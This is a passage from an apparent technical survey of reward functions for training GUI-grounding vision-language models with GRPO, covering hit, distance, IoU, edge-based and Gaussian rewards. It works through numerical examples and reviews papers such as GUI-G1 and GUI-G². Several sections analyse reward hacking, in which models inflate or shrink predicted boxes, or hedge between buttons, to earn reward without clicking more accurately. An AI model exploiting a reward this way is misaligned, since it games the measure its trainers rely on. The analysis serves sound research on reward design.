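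Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation, which limits this when the rewards differ very little. If the eight clicks differ only horizontally and land within 5 pixels of the icon's centre, their rewards under the SE-GUI code's formula differ by at most 0.0000034. With a constant of 0.0001, no advantage in that group could exceed 0.04, so the group would hardly influence training.

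GRPO also doesn't restore small differences if something else in the group varies more. A stray click can do this, as in the example with seven near misses, and so can a malformed answer that loses its format reward. The most common case is probably a group with both hits and misses. Suppose two clicks land on the icon's centre, two land 5 pixels to the right of it, and four land 10 pixels to the right and miss the icon.

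| Clicks | Advantage under SE-GUI (paper) | Advantage under *UI-AGILE* |
|---|---|---|
| Two at the centre | +1.004 | +1.41 |
| Two at 5 pixels | +0.996 | +0.48 |
| Four at 10 pixels (misses) | −1.000 | −0.94 |

In SE-GUI's reward, the bonus for a hit determines the standard deviation, and the reward behaves like a point-in-box reward. In *UI-AGILE*, a hit at the centre counts about three times as much as a hit 5 pixels from it.

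Some algorithms don't divide by the standard deviation, so the absolute size of a difference always matters. Li and colleagues only subtract the group's mean. RLOO, one of the algorithms that Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested with the SE-GUI reward, subtracts the mean of the other answers' rewards and doesn't divide either. In both cases a difference of 0.0037 stays that small, whatever the other rewards in the group are.

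A drawback of element scaling is that it can make training discourage hits. Suppose six clicks land on the icon's centre, one lands on its border and one misses. The reward in *UI-AGILE* gives the border click an advantage of −0.88, even though it hits the icon, whereas the point-in-box reward would give it +0.38. Pushing clicks towards the centre raises accuracy only while the model's clicks scatter enough to miss sometimes.

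## Rewarding overlap between boxes, and how box size is exploited

A predicted box contains an estimate of the element's size as well as its position. Rewards for hits and distance ignore the size, while a reward for overlap depends on both. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = area(predicted ∩ target) / area(predicted ∪ target)

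Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 when two boxes coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. *UI-AGILE* notes that IoU is the standard score for finding objects in ordinary images, whereas GUI agents usually predict a click point.

### IoU as a continuous reward and as a threshold

The reward can be the IoU itself, or 1 if the IoU exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. *GRASP* (2025), which deals with remote-sensing images, not screens, uses the threshold. It also notes that a fixed threshold reduces IoU to a binary signal, and adds a softer reward based on the centres and dimensions of the two boxes.

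Continuous IoU can rank a miss above a hit. Suppose a model always predicts boxes of the right size for the example button, 200 by 40 pixels. If a box is v pixels too high or too low but otherwise aligned, the two boxes overlap over a height of 40 − v and together span a height of 40 + v, so the IoU is (40 − v)/(40 + v). A box centred on the edge click, with v = 22, scores 0.29. A box centred on the corner click is 95 pixels too far right and 17 too low, and it scores 0.18, even though only the corner click presses the button.

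A box whose centre misses the target cannot pass the threshold. If the centre lies outside the target, so does at least half of the box, so the shared area is at most half the box and the IoU is at most 0.5. However, many hits also fail the threshold. A box of the right size fails once it is more than 13 pixels too high or too low, although its centre stays on the button up to 20 pixels.

Both versions give zero to any box that doesn't touch the target. Boxes of the right size centred on the low click and the far click both score 0, so a group of such boxes provides no training signal, as with the point-in-box reward. Continuous IoU gives a signal somewhat further from the target than a reward for hits, because a box of the right size still touches the button when it is up to 40 pixels too low.

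However, whether a missed click earns any overlap reward depends on the size of the predicted box. A box centred on the low click scores 0.14 if it is 280 pixels tall, because it then covers the whole button. The model can therefore get a nonzero score by predicting a taller box, without aiming any better.

*InfiGUI-R1* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version between the two. Its box reward is IoU/0.7 when the IoU is below 0.7, and 1 otherwise. The aim is to encourage substantial overlap without punishing small deviations. On the example button, a box of the right size earns the full reward when it is up to 7 pixels too high or too low, and the box on the edge click earns 0.41.

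InfiGUI-R1 is Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained on about 32,000 items, a mix of phone tasks, GUI grounding, mathematics and 4,000 photographs from COCO, an object-detection dataset. Zhou and colleagues list its reward as the sum of a hit reward and an IoU reward, but Liu and colleagues define the two separately, with the hit reward for predicted points and the IoU reward for predicted boxes. The prompt that Zhou and colleagues reproduce asks for a point, so the IoU reward may have mattered mainly for the photographs.

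### The GUI-G1 experiment

Zhou and colleagues compared rewarding hits with rewarding overlap when the model answers with a box. They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 900 examples, 300 each from mobile, web and desktop screens, with eight sampled answers per example and no KL penalty. They used the point-in-box reward on the centre of the predicted box for hits, and continuous IoU for overlap. They also combined the two rewards, with and without an extra term for the edges of the box.

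During training they tracked accuracy, IoU and the relative size of the predicted boxes on ScreenSpot. They define relative size as the box's width plus height, divided by the screen's width plus height. For the example button, this is 240/2000 = 0.12.

| Reward | Accuracy | IoU | Size of predicted boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | rises | falls later in training | shrinks |
| IoU | falls | rises | grows |

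The paper shows these results as curves and arrows, without numbers, so the size of the effects is hard to judge. They also come from a single small model and a small training set. But the effects go in opposite directions on all three measures, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Zhou and colleagues call both outcomes reward hacking. The description fits the IoU reward well, since the model earned more reward while clicking less accurately. Whether it fits the hit reward depends on what the box is for. Benchmark accuracy went up, and smaller boxes do no harm if the system only clicks the centre. If a later step uses the size of the box, the hit reward leaves out something that matters.

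They attribute this to how GRPO selects among the sampled boxes, and give two examples. Under the hit reward it favours smaller boxes, which capture the core of the target better, and under IoU it favours larger ones, which overlap the target more. Neither preference is obvious from the formulas, since the hit reward does not include box size and IoU penalises boxes that are too large.

### Why boxes shrink under the hit reward

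The hit reward leaves the size of the box free to drift, but that doesn't explain why the drift should be downwards.

A likely reason is that the model writes two corners, which determine the centre, rather than a centre and a size. Suppose it has the top edge of the example button right, at y = 280, and both sides right, but is unsure where the bottom edge is. The centre of the predicted box is halfway between y = 280 and the predicted bottom edge.

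| Predicted bottom edge | Height of the box | Centre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290 | 10 | 285 | hit |
| 320 | 40 | 300 | hit |
| 350 | 70 | 315 | hit |
| 380 | 100 | 330 | miss |

If a box has one correct corner, its centre falls inside the target however small the box is. If the box is more than twice as tall or wide as the target, its centre falls outside. In a group of these four boxes, each hit has an advantage of +0.58 and the tallest box has −1.73. The update makes tall boxes less likely, with no corresponding pressure against short ones.

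This is a concrete mechanism for Zhou and colleagues' explanation, though they don't report how often their sampled boxes went wrong in this way. A box that takes in a neighbouring element would have a similar effect, because its centre moves towards the neighbour. The pressure should fade once nearly every sampled box hits, but without a KL penalty, nothing pulls the boxes back to their original size.

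### Why boxes grow under the IoU reward

A larger box overlaps more of the target but also adds to the area in the denominator of the IoU. Growing the box can therefore raise the IoU when the position is off, but can only lower it when the position is exactly right.

Take the example button again, 40 pixels tall, and a box that is 30 pixels too low but has the correct left and right edges. At the right height of 40 pixels, it shares a strip 10 pixels high with the button, and together they cover 70 pixels, so the IoU is 10/70 ≈ 0.14. A box 100 pixels tall with the same centre covers the whole button and scores 40/100 = 0.40. Inflating the box has nearly tripled the reward, and the click at its centre still misses. The GUI-G1 paper doesn't include this calculation, which extends easily to other errors and heights:

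| Vertical error (pixels) | IoU, box 20 tall | IoU, box 40 tall | IoU, box 60 tall | IoU, box 100 tall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Average over errors from −30 to +30, in steps of 10 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

A model that makes all these errors equally often earns the most reward with a box 60 pixels tall, 1.5 times the height of the button. A box that is too small earns less, and so does one that is much too large. Rewarding overlap therefore encourages moderately oversized boxes, and the less certain the model is about the position, the larger the best box is. The model in the GUI-G1 experiment made many errors before training, when it scored 55.5% on ScreenSpot according to Zhou and colleagues.

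Inflating a box leaves its centre in place, so inflation alone does not lower accuracy. The last column of the table suggests why accuracy still falls. A box 100 pixels tall scores 0.40 anywhere from 30 pixels too high to 30 pixels too low, but its centre hits the button only if the box is within 20 pixels of the right position. Once the boxes are large, the reward no longer distinguishes between positions near the target, so the centre can drift off it.

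An IoU reward can also reinforce misses. If one sampled box has the right size but is 18 pixels too low, it is a hit with an IoU of 0.38. The tall box that misses by 30 pixels has an IoU of 0.40, so GRPO gives it a higher advantage than the hit.

Uncertainty about which element to click has a similar effect. Suppose two buttons of equal size touch side by side, and the model can do no better than chance at picking the right one. Choosing one gives an IoU of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. A box around both buttons always gives 0.5, so plain IoU gives both strategies the same average reward, even though the centre of the larger box falls on the border between the buttons.

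In this case, the capped reward of InfiGUI-R1 favours hedging with a box around both candidates, which scores 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71, whereas choosing one scores 0.5 on average. The threshold at 0.5 gives no reward for a box around both, so it favours choosing one. Nothing in the InfiGUI-R1 paper indicates that its model learned to hedge.

### Adding a reward for the four edges

The obvious remedy is to reward hits and overlap together. Zhou and colleagues found that training could still be dominated by one of the two, so they added a third reward, R_Box, which compares the boxes edge by edge. For the left edge, they take the distance between the predicted and the true position, divide it by the width of the screen and subtract the result from 1. They do the same for the right edge, and for the top and bottom edges with the height of the screen. R_Box is the harmonic mean of these four agreements:

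R_Box = 4 / (1/a_left + 1/a_right + 1/a_top + 1/a_bottom)

It equals 1 only if all four edges are exact. The total reward is then

R = R_Hit + 0.25 · IoU + 0.125 · R_Box

With R_Box included, accuracy and IoU improved further, and the predicted boxes were closer in size to the targets. The next table applies the formula to six boxes on the example screen.

| Predicted box | Hit | IoU | R_Box | Total |
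|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.375 |
| 2 by 2 pixels, at the centre of the button | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| From (0, 0) to (1000, 600) | 1 | 0.013 | 0.65 | 1.09 |
| 30 pixels too low, 100 tall | 0 | 0.40 | 0.984 | 0.22 |
| 30 pixels too low, 40 tall | 0 | 0.14 | 0.985 | 0.16 |
| Right size, shifted 300 pixels across and 200 down | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.09 |

The first three boxes all earn 1 under the hit reward alone, but now the exact one earns clearly more. Every hit also outscores every miss, because a hit earns at least 1, while a miss has an IoU of at most 0.5 and so can't earn more than 0.25 in total. A tall miss can therefore no longer beat a hit.

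Among misses, however, the tall box still outscores the one of the right height. R_Box is almost the same for both, because the errors of the top and bottom edges add up to 60 pixels in either case. The tall box has its top edge exactly right and its bottom edge 60 pixels off, while both edges of the other box are 30 pixels off. In general, these two errors add up to twice the error of the centre or the difference in height, whichever is greater. R_Box therefore hardly penalises a wrong size until the position is roughly right.

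Even then, R_Box contributes little. If the centre is exact and the box is 60 pixels tall instead of 40, the IoU part of the total falls by 0.083 and the R_Box part by 0.0006. Distances measured against the screen have the same weakness. The claim that R_Box corrects box size directly is therefore doubtful, at least in groups where the boxes overlap the target to varying degrees.

R_Box could matter more in groups where no box touches the target. The hit reward and the IoU are then zero for all eight answers, so R_Box alone determines the advantages, even if its values differ only slightly, and it works as a distance reward for boxes. This is a plausible source of the improvement, but the published curves don't separate it from a direct effect on box size.

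### Why R_Box failed on its own

Zhou and colleagues also trained a model with R_Box as the only reward, and it failed to produce answers in the correct format. They suspect that the reward scored bad predictions too highly. The last box in the table, for example, is far from the button but still earns 0.75, because each of its edges is off by only 20% or 30% of the screen. On a display of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the same displacement in pixels would earn 0.83.

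Giving bad boxes generous rewards is not in itself a problem for GRPO, because only reward differences within the group count. But eight bad boxes rarely earn exactly the same R_Box, so GRPO strongly trains the model to prefer the least bad one. This matches the paper's remark that the reward encourages optimisation on uninformative samples.

It is less clear why the format should break down. An answer with no readable box presumably gets no reward, so it would score far below the rest of its group and have a strongly negative advantage. Zhou and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis, and something else in the set-up may be the cause.

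### What the final GUI-G1 scores reflect

The final model, GUI-G1-3B, reached 90.3% on ScreenSpot and 37.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 87.5% and 35.7% for InfiGUI-R1-3B. Zhou and colleagues credit this result to the constraint on box size, a prompt without reasoning, and a revised GRPO objective.

The two parts of the revised objective were tested separately on ScreenSpot. Standard GRPO scored 82.3%. Removing a term that divides each answer's contribution by its length raised this to 83.2%, and giving small targets more weight raised it to 83.3%. The finished model also trained on about 17,000 examples instead of 900, after a filter removed those that the starting model always or never got right. The lead over InfiGUI-R1 therefore can't be credited to the reward, especially as the two models also differ in training data and algorithm.

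### Boxes that decide whether to zoom

Box size matters most in systems that use it to decide what to do next. *AdaZoom-GUI* checks the size of the box that the model outputs after its click point. If the box is small, the system enlarges the screenshot around the click and runs the model again. A box counts as small if one side is below a lower threshold and the other is below a higher one, so a long, thin line of text also qualifies.

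The total reward is a weighted sum of a point reward and a box reward, each of which includes a part for correct format. The overlap part is the continuous IoU, with no threshold.

Judging by the published scores, a systematic error in box size could lower accuracy by several points. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the 4B model scored 61.6% without zooming and 70.6% with it. If the model inflated its boxes so much that none counted as small, the system would never zoom and would lose those 9 points. On ScreenSpot-v2, zooming only for small boxes gave 94.5%, and zooming every time gave 91.6%, so a model whose boxes had all shrunk below the thresholds would lose 2.9 points. These are extreme cases, but they show why the reward for this kind of model needs to take box size into account.

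Li and colleagues base the zooms in GUI-C² on the area of the predicted box. The first zoom happens if the box covers less than 3% of the screenshot, and the second if the next box covers less than 1.5% of the enlarged view or touches its border. The example button covers 0.8% of the screen, so a correct box triggers the first zoom. A box twice as wide and twice as tall covers 3.2%, so the system would take the first click as final.

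The zoomed region has a fixed size, regardless of the size of the predicted box. The first crop keeps 70% of the screenshot's width and height, and the second keeps 50% of what remains. When Li and colleagues scaled the crops to the predicted box instead, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro fell from 46.4% to 43.8%. They suggest that variable crops made the task harder for a 3B model to learn. Errors in box size may also have contributed, since they affect a fixed crop only if they cross the threshold.

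### A reward for crops that ignores their size

Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Eyes*, let the model choose the crop itself. In a first step it gives a point and the size of the region to be cropped or enlarged, or it declines to crop. In a second step it clicks. The total reward is 0.6 for a final hit, 0.1 for correct format and 0.3 times a reward for the crop:

r_crop = 0.7 · exp(−1.5 · (d/σ)²) + 0.3 · area(crop ∩ target) / area(target)

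Here d is the distance from the chosen point to the target box, and σ is 1.6 times the box's diagonal. For the example button, σ is 326 pixels, so the low click, 100 pixels below the button, still gets 87% of the closeness points. This leniency is reasonable for a crop, which only has to bring the target into view.

Chen and colleagues call the second term an IoU, but it divides the overlap by the target's area rather than by the union, so it measures how much of the target the crop contains. A good crop needs some surroundings, which IoU would penalise heavily. In one of their examples, the target measures 214 by 22 pixels and the model's crop 900 by 900. The crop contains the whole target, so it gets the full coverage score, while its IoU would be below 0.01. The model's first point was 17 pixels above the target, and its click after the crop landed inside the target.

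However, this term never penalizes a crop for being too large. A crop of the entire screen also gets the full reward, although it shows the model nothing new. Li and colleagues make the same criticism of coverage rewards in general, which they think lead to cautious, oversized crops. They also warn that strict IoU rewards lead to crops so tight that a small error in position cuts off the target. GUI-Eyes discourages oversized crops only indirectly, by giving them less reward if they make the final click miss.

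The coverage term also favours cropping. Chen and colleagues argue that the closeness term encourages direct answers on easy tasks, because the model can earn it without cropping. But a correct direct answer earns at most 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.21 = 0.91, whereas a correct answer after a crop that contains the target can earn 1. When all the sampled answers hit an easy target, this gap of 0.09 may be the main difference in reward within the group. GRPO would then magnify it and train the model to crop when it doesn't need to.

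Both terms still helped. The model scored 39.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro with closeness alone, 41.7% with coverage alone, and 44.8% with both. Accuracy fell to 41.2% when Chen and colleagues reduced the weight of the crop reward from 0.3 to 0.2 and added the difference to the weight of the final hit. They don't report how large the learned crops were, so it is unknown whether the model made them larger than needed, which the reward allowed.

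### Does predicting a point avoid the problem?

A model that answers with a point and trains on hits has no box to shrink or inflate, so the GUI-G1 result doesn't carry over to models such as GTA1, which earn the same hit reward for a pair of coordinates. Answering with a point is the simplest solution for a system that only has to click, and the benchmarks don't require more. The Gaussian coverage reward, by contrast, compares boxes and can also favour inflated ones.

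The problem returns when the system needs a box size for another purpose, such as deciding whether to zoom. *AdaZoom-GUI* and GUI-C² handle this by asking for a click and a box separately, so an inflated box no longer determines where the click goes. In *AdaZoom-GUI*, the model also writes the click before the box.

The separation is incomplete because GRPO, as *AdaZoom-GUI* uses it, gives one advantage to the whole answer. If all eight clicks hit and all the answers are well formed, only the IoU differs between them. The answers with the best boxes get positive advantages, and the update makes their clicks more likely too, regardless of where on the button they landed. If all eight clicks miss, the update likewise reinforces a bad click that came with a good box. Separate advantages for the click tokens and the box tokens would prevent this. GUI-C² calculates separate advantages for its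 successive zoom steps, but its reward for each full answer adds the click and box scores together.

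## Gaussian point and coverage rewards

*GUI-G²* adds two rewards together. One measures how close the centre of the predicted box is to the centre of the target, and the other measures how well the two boxes match in position and size. Both treat a box as a two-dimensional bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, so the score changes smoothly across the border of a button. The 2025 preprint and the AAAI conference version, *GUI-G2* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), give the same formulas.

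### The point reward

The bell curve for a box has its peak at the box's centre. Its standard deviations, which determine how wide it is in each direction, are

σ_x = α · width and σ_y = α · height

with α = 0.5. For the example button, they are 100 pixels horizontally and 20 pixels vertically, so each edge of the button is exactly one standard deviation from the centre. The point reward is the height of the target's curve at the predicted centre (x, y):

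R_point = exp( −½ · [ (x − c_x)²/σ_x² + (y − c_y)²/σ_y² ] )

This formula leaves out the factor of 1/(2πσ_xσ_y) in a true Gaussian density, so the reward peaks at 1 for every target. With the factor, the highest possible point reward would be 0.00008 for the example button and 0.0025 for a 16-by-16-pixel icon, which is negligible compared with the coverage reward.

The edge click is 22 pixels above the centre, or 1.1 standard deviations, and scores exp(−½ · 1.21) ≈ 0.546. A click on the middle of any of the four edges scores 0.607, and one on a corner scores 0.368. Points with equal reward form ellipses, whereas in *UI-AGILE* they form rectangles. A miss just outside the middle of a long edge can therefore score higher than a hit in a corner.

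The size of the predicted box has no effect on this reward, because the curve's width comes from the target alone.

### The coverage reward

The coverage reward turns both the predicted box and the target box into bell curves and measures how much they overlap. It uses the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which multiplies the heights of the two curves at every point, takes the square root and integrates the result over the plane:

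BC = ∫ √( N_p(x) · N_t(x) ) dx

Here N_p and N_t are proper densities, each with a total volume of 1. The coefficient is 1 if the curves are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. For two Gaussians, the integral has an exact solution:

R_coverage = exp( −⅛ (μ_p − μ_t)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_p − μ_t) − ½ ln[ det Σ / √(det Σ_p · det Σ_t) ] )

In this formula, μ_p and μ_t are the centres of the two boxes. Σ_p and Σ_t are diagonal matrices of the squared standard deviations, and Σ is the average of the two matrices. The first term in the exponent penalises the distance between the centres, relative to the average spread of the curves. The second penalises differences in width and height, and is zero when the boxes match in both.

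Because screen boxes are never tilted, the formula splits into a horizontal factor and a vertical factor, which multiply. If the centres are d pixels apart vertically and the vertical standard deviations are σ_p and σ_t, the vertical factor is

√( 2σ_pσ_t / (σ_p² + σ_t²) ) · exp( −d² / (4(σ_p² + σ_t²)) )

The square root depends only on size, and it is the same whether a box is too large or too small by a given factor. A box twice as tall as the target gets 0.894, and so does one half as tall. The coverage reward is more lenient than IoU. A box with the right centre but twice the target's width and height has a coverage reward of 0.80 and an IoU of 0.25.

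For a box of the right size centred on the edge click, the square root is 1 and the exponential is exp(−22²/3200) ≈ 0.860. The reward can be substantial even when the boxes don't overlap. A box of the right size that is 40 pixels too low only touches the button's lower edge, so its IoU is 0, but its coverage reward is 0.61.

When the predicted size is right, the coverage reward is the fourth root of the point reward (0.546 to the power of ¼ is 0.860). This gives the same bell curve at twice the width, so both rewards rank the predictions in the same order. The coverage reward adds different information only when the sampled boxes differ in size.

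### The sum has no bonus for a hit

The total reward is

R = ν · R_point + γ · R_coverage

with both weights set to 1, so the maximum is 2.

| Predicted box | Point | Coverage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right centre, twice the height | 1 | 0.894 | 1.89 |
| Right size, centred on the middle of the top edge | 0.607 | 0.882 | 1.49 |
| Right size, centred on the edge click | 0.546 | 0.860 | 1.41 |
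| From (0, 0) to (1000, 600) | 1 | 0.226 | 1.23 |
| 2 by 2 pixels, at the centre | 1 | 0.045 | 1.04 |

Moving from the top edge to the edge click turns a hit into a miss but lowers the reward by only 0.08, while the distance reward in SE-GUI drops by more than 1 at the border.

Without a bonus for a hit, the reward can favour clicking between two candidates, as a pure distance reward can. Suppose a second button of the same size is 4 pixels above the example button, and the model has only an even chance of picking the right one. The edge click is halfway between them and misses both. A box of the right size at that point earns 1.41 whichever button is the target. If the model picks one of the buttons, it earns 2 when it is right and 0.63 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.32. The effect disappears when the targets are far apart relative to their size, because the reward halfway between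 them is then close to zero.

### Do human clicks justify the bell curve?

Both versions of the paper justify the reward with data on how people click. They report that users' clicks in Android in the Wild, a large dataset for controlling Android devices, form a Gaussian distribution around the centre of the target, with a mean of 0.111 and a standard deviation of 0.429.

Neither version gives the unit of these figures, the number of clicks or the source of the target boxes. It is also unclear whether the figures describe horizontal errors, vertical errors or both together. Whether the data support α = 0.5 depends on the unit.

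If the unit is the full width of the element, people's clicks have a standard deviation of 0.43 widths, close to the 0.5 widths in the reward. But a Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation would put 26% of clicks outside the element in that direction alone, which seems too many for people using a phone. If the unit is half the width, only 2.4% would fall outside, which is more plausible, but the standard deviation would be about 0.21 widths, less than half the reward's.

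Tang and colleagues also describe the pattern as consistent with Fitts' law. That law relates the time a pointing movement takes to the target's distance and size, so it doesn't by itself imply that a click near the edge is worth less.

Even good evidence that people's clicks follow a bell curve would be a weak reason to use this reward. People aim for the middle of a button because that leaves the most room for error, and their clicks scatter because their aim is imprecise. A reward should measure how good each click is, and the scatter doesn't, because a click near the edge presses the same button as one in the centre.

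The reward wouldn't teach a model to reproduce the scatter of human clicks either. Ignoring the KL penalty, a model gets the highest reward by putting every click exactly on the centre, while a model trained to imitate people would spread its clicks around the centre.

A sounder argument for making the curve wider for larger targets is that a click can land farther from the center of a wide button than from the center of a small icon and still hit the target. This follows from the target's geometry and needs no data on people. Experiments are needed to determine whether a smooth reward of this kind improves accuracy.

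### What each component contributes

*GUI-G²* trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B for one epoch on about 100,000 examples from four datasets of mobile, desktop and web screens. The model gives eight answers per instruction, and the KL penalty has a β of 0.04. The table shows accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 with different rewards.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Point only | 92.1 |
| 0.8 × point + 0.2 × coverage | 92.2 |
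| Point + coverage, equal weights | 93.3 |
| 0.2 × point + 0.8 × coverage | 91.8 |
| Coverage only | 90.2 |
| Both, but zero unless the centre is in the target box | 88.4 |
| Both, with the same curve width for all targets | 87.8 |

The point reward does most of the work. Adding the coverage reward to it raises accuracy by 1.2 points, which is about 15 of the 1,272 instructions in the test set. The paper reports no repeated runs, so chance could explain part of a gap this small. However, accuracy rises and then falls as the weight shifts from one reward to the other, which is what one would expect if both contribute. (GRPO ignores the overall scale of the reward, so only the ratio of the two weights matters here.)

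Restricting the reward to hits lowers the score by 4.9 points, much more than removing either component does. This variant still gives a higher reward for a hit near the centre than for one near the edge, but it gives nothing for a near miss. *GUI-G²* concludes that the signal outside the box is what matters, and the comparison supports this fairly directly, since the formula inside the box is unchanged.

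The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The paper lists the untrained model at 88.8%, so training with rewards only inside the box appears to have made it slightly worse. The fixed-width variant also ends below the untrained model. Other groups have improved similar models by rewarding hits alone, which suggests that something else, such as the data or the source of the 88.8% figure, also affects these results.

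Neither version of the paper gives the width used in the fixed-width variant. The result must depend on this value, because a curve that suits a wide button is much too broad for a small icon, and one that suits the icon is nearly zero over most of the button. If the predicted boxes also use this width, the coverage reward no longer depends on their size. The loss of 5.5 points shows that one fixed width did badly, but a better one might have lost fewer points.

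In another experiment in the preprint, the model wrote out its reasoning before giving the box. Accuracy fell to 88.7%, a larger drop than from leaving out the point or coverage reward, and the average answer grew from 16 tokens to 130. This agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found for GUI-G1.

In the second, the reward was a random number unrelated to the prediction. Over 3,000 steps, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 87.9% when the number could be anything between 0 and 1, and from 88.6% to 84.5% when it was either 0 or 1. The paper attributes the larger drop to the zeros, which it describes as an absence of signal. This explanation doesn't fit GRPO, where a zero produces a negative advantage if the group also contains a one. With eight answers per group, random rewards of 0 or 1 are all equal in fewer than 1% of groups.

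The first accuracies reported for the two random rewards are more informative. They differ by 2 points even though neither reward contains any information about the target, and the higher accuracy exceeds the 90.2% for coverage alone. Differences of one or two points in this set-up may therefore have little to do with the reward.

### Two scores for the same formula

The papers' tests of the curve's width are inconsistent because they report different scores for the same formula. The chosen setting, with standard deviations of 0.5 times the width and height, scores 93.3%. A variant called the "1σ principle", with standard deviations of the width and height divided by 2, scores 91.43%.

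| Name in the paper | Horizontal standard deviation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 0.5 × width | 93.3 |
| 1σ principle | width / 2 | 91.43 |
| 2σ principle | 2 × width | 92.92 |
| 3σ principle | 3 × width | 92.22 |

The conference version doesn't resolve this. Tang and colleagues repeat the same definitions and scores. They also call the 1σ variant overly restrictive, although its curve is as wide as the one they recommend. They say α = 0.5 aligns with the 2σ variant, whose curve is four times as wide.

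The width given for the 1σ variant may be a misprint. If the variant actually used the full width, the three variants would follow a regular pattern of one, two and three times the width. But its curve would then be wider than the recommended one, so it would make no sense to call it too restrictive.

The two scores may also come from separate runs of the same setting. The 1.9-point difference would then be due to chance, and it is larger than the 1.2 points attributed to the coverage reward. A later paper, *GUI-AC* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), provides some evidence against this explanation. It repeated training three times with a similar reward and found a standard deviation of about 0.4 points on ScreenSpot-v2. However, it used a smaller model and different training data, so the figure may not apply here.

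Under either explanation, the experiments provide little evidence about the best width. Leaving the 1σ variant aside, making the curve four or six times as wide lowers accuracy by only 0.4 or 1.1 points. Such small drops are not very surprising, because multiplying both standard deviations by the same number changes how far apart the point reward scores the sampled clicks but not how it ranks them.

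### Does the coverage reward favour oversized boxes?

In the GUI-G1 experiment, boxes grew when the model trained on IoU. The coverage reward also compares two boxes, so it may create a similar incentive. The vertical factor above makes this easy to check.

Suppose a box is centred on the low click, 120 pixels below the centre of the button, and has the correct left and right edges. If the box has the right height of 40 pixels, the vertical standard deviations of the box and the button are both 20, and the coverage reward is exp(−120²/3200) = exp(−4.5) ≈ 0.011. If the box is six times as tall, its vertical standard deviation is 120. The size part of the formula falls to √(12/37) ≈ 0.57, but the distance part rises to exp(−36/148) ≈ 0.78, and their product is 0.45. Making the box taller multiplies the reward by about 40, even though the click is still 120 pixels too low.

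Setting the derivative of the vertical factor to zero gives the best height for any error. If k is the height of the predicted box divided by that of the target, and D is (d/σ_t)², the reward is highest when

k² = ( D + √(D² + 4) ) / 2

At D = 0, this gives k = 1, so the best box is the right size only when its position is exactly right, and is too tall otherwise.

| Error of the centre (pixels) | Point reward | Coverage, right height | Best height (pixels) | Coverage, best height |
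|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.969 | 43 | 0.970 |
| 22 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 53 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 82 | 0.73 |
| 60 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 121 | 0.62 |
| 120 | 0.00000002 | 0.01 | 240 | 0.45 |

For large errors, the best height is about twice the distance between the centres, so the near edge of the box reaches the centre of the button. The incentive to predict a taller box is stronger than with IoU, where no box centred on the low click can score more than 0.14.

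In GRPO, this matters most when all the sampled boxes miss by about the same distance. Suppose four boxes are centred on the low click, with heights of 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels. The point rewards are nearly zero, and the coverage rewards are 0.01, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.45, which gives advantages of −1.34, −0.58, +0.84 and +1.08. The update therefore teaches the model to predict taller boxes and gives it no information about where to click.

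The incentive is much weaker when the position is roughly right. If the errors are spread evenly from −30 to +30 pixels, in steps of 10, boxes 40 and 60 pixels tall both earn an average coverage reward of 0.89, and a box 50 pixels tall earns only slightly more, 0.90. The point reward also limits the damage, because a taller box does not increase it. A box of the right height that is 40 pixels too low earns 0.74 in total, more than any box centred on the low click. If the sampled clicks vary in position, GRPO will therefore tend to favour the nearer ones.

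Inflated boxes could help at first. A tall box has a wide curve, so its reward still changes noticeably as it moves from 120 to 80 pixels away, and the best height shrinks as the position improves. A wider curve for all boxes would have a similar effect without inflation. With standard deviations of twice the width and height, as in the 2σ variant, a box of the right height on the low click earns 0.75, and using the best height, 65 pixels, raises this only to 0.81.

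It is unknown whether models trained this way inflate their boxes. Neither version of the GUI-G² paper reports the sizes of the predicted boxes, and neither do the two later papers that reuse the reward. The model trained with the coverage reward alone scored 1.9 points lower than the one trained with the point reward alone, which is compatible with some inflation. But it still scored above the 88.8% listed for the untrained model, so any inflation didn't prevent it from learning to click.

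### GUI-AiF adds a bonus for scatter

Later papers have reused the Gaussian rewards for continual learning, in which a model trains on one kind of screen after another and should retain what it learned earlier. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual GUI Agents*, train Qwen2.5-VL-3B on mobile, then desktop, then web screens. In a separate experiment, they move from normal to high-resolution screens. Their method, GUI-AiF, keeps the point and coverage rewards and adds a bonus when the sampled boxes differ from one another:

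bonus = 15 · R_p + 0.5 · R_r

R_p is the average squared distance of the predicted centres from their mean. R_r is the average Bhattacharyya distance between all pairs of predicted boxes. This distance is minus the logarithm of the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which the coverage reward uses to favour boxes that resemble the target. GUI-AiF's bonus instead favours boxes that differ from each other. It is meant to keep the model from adapting too closely to the positions and sizes typical of one kind of screen.

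The bonus is the same for every answer in a group, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the bonus would cancel out if it were part of the reward. Liu and colleagues instead add it to the advantages after the subtraction. Within a group, this makes all the answers more likely, including the misses. Across many groups, it reinforces answers from widely scattered groups more than answers from tightly clustered ones, so on average it encourages scatter.

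The table shows accuracy after training on all three kinds of screen.

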